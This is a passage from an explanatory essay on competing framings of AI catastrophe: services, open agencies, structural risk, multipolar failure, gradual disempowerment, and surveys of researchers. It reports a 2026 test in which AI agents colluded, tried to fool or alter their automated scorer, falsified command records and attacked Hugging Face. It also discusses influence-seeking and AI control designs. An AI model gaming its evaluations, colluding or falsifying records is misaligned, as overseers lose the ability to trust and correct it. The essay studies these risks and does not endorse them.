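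Critics also found the word "service" too vague. Ngo thought Drexler had replaced one vague idea, AGI, with another. Dai pointed out that the term covered everything from an image classifier to a strategic planner, and that the more advanced services were hard to tell apart from AGI. Such a broad term makes the forecast harder to test, because almost anything a company sells could count as evidence for it.

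*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, by an admirer who has read him for more than a decade, lists similar difficulties in his later work. The writing is abstract and dense, challenges concepts that readers take for granted, and avoids some obvious questions, including when people would want agents even if they had other powerful systems. The admirer once hoped that others could translate Drexler for new audiences but came to think that readers need to work the ideas out again for themselves, which is a lot to ask of people who already have a research programme.

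### What Drexler conceded in 2023

OpenAI published its paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report came out. In 2023, after GPT-4's release, Drexler compared most of the report's chapters with what had happened. He judged that his abstract model fitted reality quite well, although the technology was very different from anything he had anticipated.

Drexler's largest concession was about specialisation. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He took this as evidence that general ability can support focused work, since developers were adapting general models to particular tasks through further training and instructions. He also said that language models, by putting so many functions in one system, significantly but not decisively undercut his argument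 that AGI agents would be more complicated to build than services.

Drexler had also changed his mind about agents. Language models had led him to think that general agents might be easier to build than he had believed, and that people would probably develop them. Depending on its instructions, a model without goals could readily play the part of an agent with bounded goals or propose plans for world conquest, which Drexler described as "far from reassuring". People might therefore need no conceptual breakthrough to turn existing services into an agent, an answer to Dai's question that he had not expected in 2019.

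Other developments fit Drexler's model better. Language models learn from text without needing to act in the world, which supported his distinction between learning and competence. They can predict what people would approve of, as he had forecast, and developers were using them to generate training data for other models. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unitary agent would be more valuable or safer than a well-organised group of task-focused systems. One commenter suggested that a person who simply wants more money would value an agent that could earn it with little supervision.

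Drexler was assessing his own report, and his favourable overall verdict rests on its most abstract claims. A product like ChatGPT fits the report's definition of a service, but so would many products that had nothing to do with his ideas. His specific expectations about what services would look like and how hard agents would be to build were easier to test, and he admitted that both had held up poorly. This weakened his proposal less than his forecasts, because if agents are easier to build than he thought, there is more reason to look for a safer way to organise the same abilities.

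### From services to open agencies

In February 2023, Drexler proposed the "open agency" as an alternative to the single agent. It works like a well-run institution. Several AI models propose plans, other models criticise and compare them, and people choose one. Task-focused agents then carry out that plan in small steps with fixed schedules and budgets, while other systems monitor the results so that people can revise the plan.

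| Safety problem | Single agent | Open agency |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the goal | The agent may resist | People give the planners a new instruction |
| Understanding the plan | It may stay hidden inside the system | Planners write it down for others to read |
| Seeking power | An open-ended goal can reward it | Each task has a time limit and a budget |
| Correcting mistakes | People may get only one chance | People direct and adjust the systems continually |

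The cancer institute would now ask several models for research plans instead of one. If a plan included a hidden attempt to control the supply of laboratory equipment, rival planners and critics could expose it. Drexler had argued in 2019 that collusion between superintelligent systems is fragile, because it fails if even some of them have reason to report the others.

This model answers Ngo's dilemma more directly than the 2019 report did. Drexler separates the roles, and the systems that fill them can be as capable as anyone likes. A single large model could in principle take every role, so his argument no longer needed AI to develop as a collection of specialists. But if the planner and its critics are copies of one model, they may all miss the same problems, and the institute would have much less protection than one would expect from the number of critics. Drexler therefore wanted the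 systems to be diverse and independent, which takes extra effort and money. He also acknowledged that preventing dangerous agents everywhere might require difficult human coordination.

David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes online as davidad, used the same name for a more demanding design. His draft, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, was public by December 2022, two months before Drexler's post. It separates three jobs: learning how the world works and what people want, planning, and acting. Several parts of the design are given to "AI services". Some would help scientists build a mathematical model of the world that people could understand, and others would help people state their wishes in the model's terms. An AI system would then look for a policy, and a computer would have to verify that the policy was safe before anyone used it.

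The verification allows for uncertainty about the world by testing a policy π against a whole set M of possible models. In simplified form, the policy passes only if

the highest value of P(harm | π, m), for any m in M, is at most δ

where δ is the greatest risk people will accept. Suppose three models put the risk of a policy at 0.1%, 0.2% and 2.4%, and the limit is 1%. The average is 0.9%, which would pass, but the policy fails because one plausible model puts the risk at 2.4%. An AI that hoped to slip something harmful past its checkers would have to find a plan that looked safe in every model.

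Dalrymple wanted proof, whereas Drexler relied on good organisation to catch mistakes. The proof is only as good as the set of models, so the plan depends on people describing the world accurately enough to cover the relevant dangers and clearly enough to be understood. One commenter called this far too ambitious and recommended starting with much simpler simulated worlds. Another said that finding a suitable policy might be as hard as building and aligning an AGI. Dalrymple thought each of his assumptions was plausible and that if one failed, people would find out before using the system.

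The design led to a UK government programme, Safeguarded AI, run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In a note added in March 2024, Dalrymple said that his thesis for the programme had largely replaced the draft. He had stopped using "Open Agency Architecture" as the name of a particular design but still considered Safeguarded AI to be an open agency architecture. The programme is the clearest sign that an institution took up ideas related to CAIS. It shares CAIS's division of roles, but ARIA did not adopt Drexler's forecast that AI would develop as a collection of services, and Dalrymple added the use of mathematical proof.

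### Drexler's later essays

From 2024, Drexler extended the argument to military strategy and international cooperation in *AI Prospects*, a series of online essays. In January 2025 he argued that people could use advanced AI for safety without having to trust it. In an essay that June, he accounted for language models by treating the generalist as one more specialised role in a larger system. In November he returned to the origins of the agent picture in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025), arguing that biological evolution had shaped people's intuitions about intelligence.

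He later collected 27 of these articles in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. There he accepts that instrumental convergence applies to an AI with persistent, unbounded goals, but argues that such goals depend on how people design and use AI, and that an AI can be highly capable without them. He also says that development has moved in his direction, because systems with many components have become dominant and companies use "agentic" software to organise limited tasks.

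The growth of such systems supports the services model less than it seems to, because a company can divide its work among a hundred bounded components and still have them all serve one open-ended goal. Drexler claims that for bounded tasks, optimisation means using as few resources as possible. This holds for a service that earns £100 for a finished translation, which does better to spend £5 on computing than £50. But if every £1 of computing brings in £2 of sales, a system that maximises profit should buy as much computing as it can. This is Ngo's company without a chief executive, the danger that Drexler himself singled out in 2019. Dividing the work into services doesn't prevent it unless someone also limits the goal.

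The new essays ran into some of the same difficulties as before. Drexler disclosed that Anthropic's Claude had identified and summarised the core ideas for the *Framework*, and that he had then directed the revisions and edited the text. One LessWrong reader found the result almost unreadable, full of large metaphors that explained no mechanism. The admirer who had recommended it as a starting point toned down the recommendation. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic asked why anyone should trust Drexler, given that he had predicted in 1995 that advanced nanotechnology and uploaded minds would exist by 2026. But another reader there said that his essay on why AI systems don't want anything had changed their view of existential risk more than anything else since the release of ChatGPT.

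## How did risks from many interacting AI systems become a research subject?

Robin Hanson doubted before Drexler did that a single machine would dominate the rest. In 2008 he argued that many competing parties would share in AI progress, and he thought this was good news. Other researchers later worried that many systems could together cause a disaster that none of their owners wanted.

### Hanson's case against a single winner

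In November 2008, in the posts that open his collected debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson described an imaginary company called UberTool. It chooses a set of tools useful for improving one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge with costs low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed without displacing anyone. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are seldom enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate across a large community of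 builders and users.

Competitors stay closer together when progress comes from many small improvements than when it comes from one large insight. Suppose a product's quality depends on 1,000 improvements worth one point each, and every firm has an even chance of finding each one. About 95% of firms will score between 468 and 532, so the leader will be only slightly ahead. If quality instead depends on a single insight worth 1,000 points, half the firms will score 1,000 and the other half will score zero. Hanson listed other conditions that keep competitors close, including shared standards, leaks of information and dependence on one another's supplies.

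Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's factors and added some of his own. The most important was how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for further improvement. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Engelbart's tools helped his team but didn't improve their brains, whereas an AI might redesign the system that does the designing.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists had (Hanson 2011, *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*). Yudkowsky led by 45 votes to 40 before the debate, and Hanson led by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson put little weight on the result because he thought contrarians usually won such debates.

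Hanson's forecast about who would hold power weakened the agent picture because it had no single AI pulling ahead of everyone else. But he didn't propose another source of danger, and he wrote that leakier information seemed "to bode well for our future". The ecosystem view also needed an argument that competition among many parties can itself do harm.

### Structural risk

In 2019, most analysts divided AI risks into misuse, where somebody uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way its makers didn't intend. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, written for a policy audience, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) wanted analysts to look further back, at the incentives and surroundings that made that step likely. They called this a structural perspective.

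In many situations, the danger would not have been much lower if one engineer had been more careful or one criminal had lacked access, because someone else would soon have done the same thing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow.

AI might weaken nuclear deterrence even if nobody misuses it, no AI system malfunctions, and no autonomous weapons are used. A country is less likely to suffer a nuclear attack if it can strike back afterwards, so it hides some of its missiles and submarines. If AI helps a rival find them, the country may fear losing its weapons and fire first in a crisis.

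Incentives can also help cause what looks like a technical accident. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the emergency brake off. Commentators had at first blamed the car's vision system. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

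The Uber case fits the accident category and the structural perspective equally well. The forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* therefore warns against treating structural risks as a separate list. If structure is a way of looking at risks, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk is structural. The structural perspective applies widely but is hard to turn into a research programme, because almost any disaster has incentives behind it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mainly recommended bringing social scientists and historians into AI policy and starting early on shared rules and institutions.

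### Getting what people can measure

A month later, on 17 March 2019, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published *What failure looks like*, a different account of how things might go wrong. Christiano (2019) described two failures that could spread through a whole society, and rejected the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise.

The slower failure happens because some goals are harder to measure than others. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as persuading a voter, but badly for goals such as helping the voter work out which candidate would make society better. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so it widens the gap between how well people can pursue the two kinds of goal.

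Suppose a city has 1,000 crimes a year and residents report half of them. Preventing 100 crimes will cut reports from 500 to 450. Discouraging complaints, so that residents report only 30% of crimes, will cut reports to 300 without preventing any crime. A police system rewarded for reducing reports will therefore favour the second method. Officials can notice this and change the measure, but Christiano expected that to become harder as society grew more complicated. Eventually officials would need AI to find the faults in their measures, and they would have to judge that AI by some measure too.

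In the story Christiano called "going out with a whimper", companies profit by manipulating customers, and advisers persuade investors that their money is having an effect. People do get richer for a while, but they gradually lose the ability to influence where society is heading, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

The faster failure, called "going out with a bang", is closer to the agent picture. Training tries out a huge number of possible behaviors and keeps those that score well. Some may amount to seeking influence for its own sake. Scoring well in training helps a system gain influence, so testing could reward influence-seeking instead of removing it. Such systems would behave helpfully while people could still replace them. Then, during a war or a serious cyberattack, several might fail at once, and people might be too dependent on them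 to recover.

Christiano still used the agent picture. He said these would be the most important problems if researchers failed at "intent alignment", getting an AI to try to do what its users want. He also said that if progress was fast enough, his expectations would look more like the stereotype. He mainly changed the picture by spreading the dangerous goals across many systems and having them gain influence through ordinary business. One reader worried that the quiet tone would lead people to imagine a future without robot armies, even though the AI systems in the story would end up controlling any army that mattered.

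### The company that runs itself

Andrew Critch, who later wrote TASRA with Stuart Russell, moved further from the agent picture. In March 2021 Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, told several stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine is the cause. The main one is an earlier version of the production web that he and Russell described in TASRA. It develops as follows:

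1. Management software goes from advising managers to replacing many of them, and even some chief executives. Firms that automate less fall behind.
2. The most automated firms make deals faster, so those in materials, construction and utilities trade more with one another. With robotic factories, they can eventually operate without supplies from any other company.
3. One firm develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most of the firms have no human workers. The former staff leave with generous retirement packages.
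4. Banks run by people are too slow for these firms, which switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the records they used to audit.
5. Goods become so cheap that nobody can easily show in court that the firms do harm. Even their own board members can't tell whether the firms are serving people or only keeping them quiet.
6. People finally agree that the firms' aims are incompatible with human survival. By then the factories are well defended and everyone relies on them.

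Critch then changed the details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate too and keep up with the firms. Governments in that version demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract more business until the others relax theirs. Each version ends the same way because the pressure to produce more at lower cost doesn't change.

He called this a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it continues after a disturbance, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter much who carries out each step. His example was a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and that friend catches up. Different people may lead at different times. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop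 the concept, said it focuses on roles such as producer and consumer, and on whether a market has monopolies, unions or effective regulation, more than on what a particular firm does.

A shorter story shows why human approval might not help. Two countries each build a system to detect attacks and promise to answer any attack with total destruction. In one version, the system retaliates automatically, and a malfunction kills everyone. In the other, the system only informs people, which makes it a tool in Karnofsky's sense. Those people are under public orders to retaliate, and the same malfunction misleads them into giving the command, which also kills everyone.

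Critch's variations show that his argument doesn't depend on the order of events. They are weaker evidence that nobody could stop the process, because he wrote every version so that governments fall behind. He believed the problem was tractable but chose to describe it before proposing solutions.

### Would aligned AI protect its owners?

Some readers thought Critch had only described the usual alignment problem with more machines. They asked why a company whose AI really served its shareholders would produce goods that no human wanted, or let its owners run out of oxygen. Christiano, whose own stories had also involved many systems, was one of these critics. He expected an aligned AI chief executive to explain the danger to the board and help it negotiate an agreement with other companies. Another reader suggested that people could let their aligned AI systems design such agreements.

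Critch replied in the comments that alignment comes in degrees. In his example, the AI chief executive at first checks its decisions with the board regularly. The board finds that these meetings slow the company down and tells the AI to hold fewer. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but it obeys. Every board would prefer all the companies to slow down, but a company that did so alone would fall behind.

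The following profits, in millions of dollars a year, show the position of two such companies:

| | Company B keeps its meetings | Company B drops them |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A keeps its meetings** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 2, B earns 14 |
| **Company A drops its meetings** | A earns 14, B earns 2 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

Each company earns more by dropping its meetings, whatever the other does. An AI that maximizes only its owner's profit will recommend dropping them, and both companies will earn 6 instead of 10. A binding agreement would solve this. Christiano expected capable AI to make such agreements easier. Critch thought they would require substantial new research on bargaining, and cited competition law as one obstacle to agreements between companies.

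Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how much a company would lose by looking after people. Christiano thought it would lose very little, and Critch agreed about the long run but not about the early years of competition. Both could be right, because sharing the proceeds with people may slow a company's growth much less than letting them stay in charge. A company that reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year will be about 117 times its original size after 50 years. If it spends one hundredth of that growth on people, it will grow by 9.9% a year and reach about 112 times its original size. But if waiting for human decisions halves its growth to 5%, it will reach only about 11 times.

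Christiano's objection is strong against the final steps of the production web, because Critch never fully explained why companies whose AI systems mostly served their owners would keep building factories while the owners starved. The objection is weaker against the earlier steps, where people give up control because each of them gains by doing so. An AI that serves shareholders also may not protect people who own no shares.

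Critch saw the two views as compatible, like chemistry and biology, which describe the same body at different levels. Someone thinking about agents would try to give each AI a strong preference against harming humanity, while someone thinking about the process would try to reduce competitive pressure. He considered both kinds of work valuable and arguably necessary.

### How people could lose influence gradually

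*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) answered part of Christiano's question by explaining why society serves human interests. People influence society partly through deliberate choices, such as voting, striking and deciding what to buy, but much of their influence comes from being needed. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have reasons to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. The paper argued that AI could remove those reasons.

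| | Why it needs people now | How AI could change this |
|---|---|---|
| **Economy** | People do most of the work and use their wages to buy what companies produce | AI does the work, so people earn less and companies have less reason to produce what they want |
| **Culture** | Ideas spread through people, so ideas that destroy their followers tend to die out | AI systems create ideas and pass them on, even ones that harm people |
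| **State** | Governments rely on people for taxes, for soldiers and officials, and for willingness to obey the law | Taxes on AI companies replace taxes on workers, and machines replace many soldiers and officials |

In the United States, consumer spending accounts for about 70% of the economy and wages for about 60%. The wage share has stayed fairly stable for over a century because earlier machines took over particular tasks and people moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues thought AI might be different because it could eventually do the tasks people moved to as well.

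Suppose a government gets £80 of every £100 in revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending. A general strike that cuts those taxes by a quarter costs it £20. If AI companies later supply most of the revenue and people supply only £20, the same strike costs £5. People could still vote, but they would have less power to pressure the government by striking.

Kulveit and colleagues compared such a government to oil-rich states, which depend little on taxing their citizens and are often less responsive to them. The comparison supports the mechanism but doesn't show that the result is inevitable. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive a change in where the government's money comes from. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its army, courts and ministries, and AI could remove that dependence too.

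Kulveit and colleagues argued that the economy, culture and the state may not keep one another in check, because each attempt to fix a problem in one can move it to another. If people lose their wages, the government can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People could then buy what they need, but they would depend for money on a government that no longer depends on them. Voters could demand more control over the government in response, but that would make politics depend more on public opinion, which AI would increasingly shape by choosing and writing what people read. AI companies could meanwhile use their wealth to influence both the government and the public, as tobacco companies did for decades.

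People might stay comfortable in the early stages. Kulveit and colleagues distinguished relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer but make fewer of the important decisions, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to obtain food, land or energy because AI-run businesses can pay more. This could happen without any AI planning it, even if every system did exactly what its immediate user asked, so they thought aligning individual systems was not enough. They proposed measuring human influence, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, but said that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

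### Would society fight back?

The obvious objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh is that people would notice. Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, made this criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He accepted that the two accounts had made AI risk more realistic by including politics and culture, but objected that all the feedback they describe runs in one direction. In both, each loss of influence leads to another, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

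Jedlička thought history made this unlikely. People's beliefs about a technology shape how they react to it and can start political movements. If many people believe that AI will make them powerless, they could restrict it, and the belief would then change the outcome, as in a bank run. Jedlička therefore thought more outcomes were possible than the gradual accounts allow, including sudden reversals and serious conflict. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is an early example of organised opposition, though Congress has not passed it.

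Kulveit and colleagues had considered whether people would notice and coordinate. They argued that anyone who resisted automation would lose ground to those who didn't, and that governments could use AI to predict and suppress protests. These arguments explain why opposition might fail but don't show that it usually would. Countries have different governments, and a movement that forms early would face a state that still needs its citizens.

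Jedlička's criticism mainly weakens the forecast that disempowerment will proceed smoothly. It does not affect the claim that people would lose much of their influence if nobody needed them. He also warned that the worst disruptions might come before advanced AI arrives, because people expect it, and he did not argue that opposition would make the transition safe.

### Research on groups of agents

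Gradual disempowerment involves whole societies, which makes it hard to test. Other researchers took up smaller problems. In February 2025 Lewis Hammond and colleagues published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation. They described three ways a group of AI agents can fail. Agents with the same goal may miscoordinate, like two self-driving cars that each wait for the other to move. Agents with different goals may come into conflict. Agents that ought to compete may collude, as two pricing programs would if they learned to keep prices high.

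*Distributional AGI Safety*, which Google DeepMind researchers published in December 2025, considered how general intelligence might arise from a group of AI agents. In a forecast close to CAIS, specialised agents could pass tasks to one another until the network could do things that none of them could do alone. A developer that tested each agent separately might never notice these abilities. The researchers proposed letting agents trade in controlled markets, with audits, reputation records and limits on contact with the outside world.

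The subject also entered catalogues of risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classified risks partly by whether they came from a single agent or from interactions in which nobody can trace the harm to one agent. In August 2026 the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026), a long report with sections on failures in agent interaction and ways of controlling them. Policymakers as well as researchers had now taken up the subject, although the report does not oblige anyone to use the controls.

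### What 1,200 OpenAI agents did

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to communicate through a shared software service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

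Many of the agents had impossible tasks because of a fault in the test. They looked for a general way to cheat and soon found how to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got them. Most of their joint work went into fooling or altering the scorer, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

METR had two staff members and a contractor at OpenAI for six days. They relied heavily on AI to read transcripts too long for people to read in full. They described this AI as often unreliable. Their data also missed a small part of the agents' activity. These limits affect the details more than the main finding, because the investigators had the messages themselves.

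The incident supports the ecosystem view. The group reached milestones its members could not have reached alone, so tests of one agent at a time would have underestimated the danger. Its projects also outlasted individual agents. The agent that started the message board passed its research to a newcomer, which gave hundreds of assignments to others. This resembles Critch's walking group, in which the journey continues under a different leader.

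The test is also evidence against Drexler's argument that collusion between AI systems is fragile. Agents running on different models cooperated, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. However, their goals were mostly the same, and OpenAI hadn't set them up to check one another. Drexler's open agency would use independent critics with a reason to report misconduct, which this test didn't include.

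The agent picture gains at least as much support. The agents pursued a goal their developer didn't want, tried to deceive the system that judged them, and researched ways to falsify records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some falsified commands, though only on a small scale. But the agents were trying to pass a test, which is a much narrower aim than power over the world.

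Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, described "a whole ecosystem" of agents in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, but her conclusion still relied on the agent picture. Compared with the cheating that researchers had known about six months earlier, the incident felt to her more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She feared that a group of agents would hide inside an AI company, recruit newer models and gradually gain control of the company's research. This is an informed personal judgement, and it depends on future agents developing longer-term aims than these had. It also combines the two framings, since the dangerous agent is now a group.

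The incident provides much less evidence about gradual disempowerment. It lasted days, involved one company's agents and didn't arise because people had lost their jobs or their votes. Stricter separation between the agents might have prevented it, whereas no single company could reverse the changes that Kulveit and colleagues described.

### An addition to the agent picture

The ecosystem view spread mostly as an addition to existing research, so researchers could accept it and continue to work on agents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked analysts to "complement" their work on misuse and accidents. Christiano's two failure scenarios both depended on an unsolved alignment problem, and they became familiar enough that a 2021 survey asked researchers how likely they were. Dafoe later recommended a varied research portfolio that included superintelligent agents, a diverse ecology of AI systems, and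 AI as an ordinary but far-reaching technology.

That made the ecosystem view easier to adopt than tool AI or CAIS, whose supporters had told the field that its central forecast was probably wrong. It also let people acknowledge the new risks without changing what they did. In 2021 Critch complained that technical researchers on existential risk were almost entirely separate from those who studied groups of agents. He cited *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which Dafoe had written with DeepMind researchers, as a promising exception. One of those researchers, Joel Leibo, was not on DeepMind's safety team.

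Kulveit and colleagues came closest to proposing a replacement, because they argued that catastrophe could follow even if every AI system did what its user asked. But they presented this scenario as an alternative that deserved attention, and didn't deny that a sudden takeover was possible. Chin likewise included both sudden and gradual loss of control among six catastrophic risks, but noted that leading AI companies typically assessed their models only for abilities related to the sudden kind, along with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. A company can test whether its own model is able to escape supervision, but gradual loss of control also depends on things it can't learn from the model alone, such as whether a country will still need its citizens.

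## How much support did each framing have among researchers?

A 2020 survey showed that safety researchers disagreed widely about how an AI catastrophe would happen. Most papers on existential risk nevertheless concerned a single advanced system with the wrong goals, as Critch and Russell observed in 2023.

### What safety researchers expected in 2020

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent an online survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The researchers invited worked independently or at organisations such as MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy. Clarke and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to have been responsible.

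| Scenario | What happens | Closest framing |
|---|---|---|
| Single superintelligence | One AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Agent picture |
| Influence-seeking | Training accidentally produces several AIs that seek influence, and they later fail catastrophically | Agent picture, with many agents |
| Easily measured goals | AIs pursue what people can measure instead of what people care about | Ecosystem view |
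| War | Developments in AI lead to a catastrophic war between humans | Ecosystem view |
| Misuse | Somebody deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe | Karnofsky's worry about a tool's owner |

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five, and 20% for "other scenarios". (Medians, unlike averages, need not add up to 100%.)

Individual researchers' estimates were much less even across scenarios than the medians. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Respondents had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6. In Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, Scott Alexander concluded that people in the field had no unified picture of what would go wrong. He noticed that they leaned slightly towards dangers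 in their own line of work, with policy researchers more worried about war and misuse and technical researchers more worried about unsolved technical problems.

The agent picture, broadly defined, still had a lot of support. The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the first three scenarios in the table, all of which involve AI pursuing the wrong goals. But the original version had lost support. About 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the single-superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field.

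Clarke and colleagues pointed out that this scenario had nevertheless received far more scrutiny than the others. Most of the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years or so, and most of the scenarios that respondents described under "other" had no public write-up. A literature takes years to build, so it may reflect what researchers believed when they entered the field more than what they believe now.

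### What a conditional probability leaves out

The respondents were dividing up a catastrophe that they had to assume had happened. To find out how likely a researcher thinks a scenario is, one also needs to know how likely the researcher thinks any AI catastrophe is:

P(scenario) = P(catastrophe) × P(scenario | catastrophe)

Suppose one researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% and attributes half of that risk to a single superintelligence, making the scenario 1% likely. Another puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% and attributes a tenth of it to a single superintelligence, making the scenario 4% likely. The second researcher looks much less worried about superintelligence in the survey but considers the scenario four times as probable. Respondents' estimates of the overall risk did differ this much, ranging from 0.1% to 100% according to Astral Codex Ten.

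A scenario's share of the total risk can also fall without the scenario becoming less plausible. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 6% chance of a catastrophe from a single superintelligence and a 4% chance of some other AI catastrophe. After reading about war and misuse, the researcher raises the second figure to 24%. Superintelligence's share then falls from 60% to 20%, even though the researcher still gives it a 6% chance. Clarke and colleagues warned of something similar when they reported the 69% figure, saying that respondents might have come to think another disaster would happen first.

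Clarke and colleagues also asked only how harm would come about, not whether AI would develop as a collection of services or whether people should build tools or oracles. A respondent could accept Drexler's whole forecast and still expect those services to cause a war.

### Votes and citations

A few months after the survey, LessWrong users voted on the best posts of 2019. The *2019 Review* had 88 voters and 116 posts, and the site's moderators gave more weight to the 61 voters with at least 1,000 karma, the points users earn when others vote for their contributions. Christiano's "What failure looks like", the source of two of the survey's five scenarios, came first among those 61 voters. Shah's summary of CAIS, published two months before Christiano's post, was not in the top 15.

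The posts in second and third place were also relevant to the rival framings. "Risks from Learned Optimization" explains how training might produce a system with its own goals, a version of the agent picture suited to machine learning. "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" is a story about a prediction machine whose forecasts change what happens, which is the problem the counterfactual oracle was meant to solve. Although nobody was selling such an oracle, users were therefore still interested in at least one idea from the oracle literature.

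These votes measure how much people valued a post, not whether they accepted its framing. One post on the ballot, which reproduced a debate about instrumental convergence between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and others, received no positive votes. That doesn't show that LessWrong had rejected instrumental convergence. A reviewer called the debate historically important but not very illuminating. Votes also depend on a post's format, and Christiano's post was a short original essay, while Shah's summarized somebody else's long report. Some voters said they had given no votes to many AI posts because they couldn't judge them, although another user found that AI posts had received about as many votes as the rest.

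Citation counts have a different bias. Bostrom set out the agent picture in papers and a book, Drexler published a technical report through an institute, and Christiano, Critch and janus wrote forum posts. Academics who borrow an idea from a forum may cite a later paper instead, which makes the idea look less influential than it was. Critics also cite work they reject, so even a complete count would measure attention, not agreement.

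### Tools or agents?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of mostly researchers who didn't work on AI risk, unlike the people Clarke and colleagues had surveyed. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. Respondents rated a series of statements from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

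The researchers' beliefs formed two clusters, which Field called the "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent" perspectives. People who expected future AI to be a tool without its own goals also tended to think that its catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always turn it off. Those in the second cluster expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

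Many respondents held beliefs from both of the opposing clusters. Some 43% agreed that catastrophic risks were overstated, and 77% agreed with a statement from the opposite cluster, that technical researchers should be concerned about those risks. These add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents must have agreed with both. Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25. At a correlation of 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

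The average ratings differed by profession:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

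Overall, 37% of respondents agreed that future AIs would be tools without goals. On average, safety researchers leaned towards disagreeing, industry respondents leaned towards agreeing, and academics were close to neutral. Safety researchers and academics differed by only about half a point on this question, compared with more than one and a half points on whether people could always turn AI off. If these averages are representative, the professions disagree more about whether people can control AI than about whether it will have goals.

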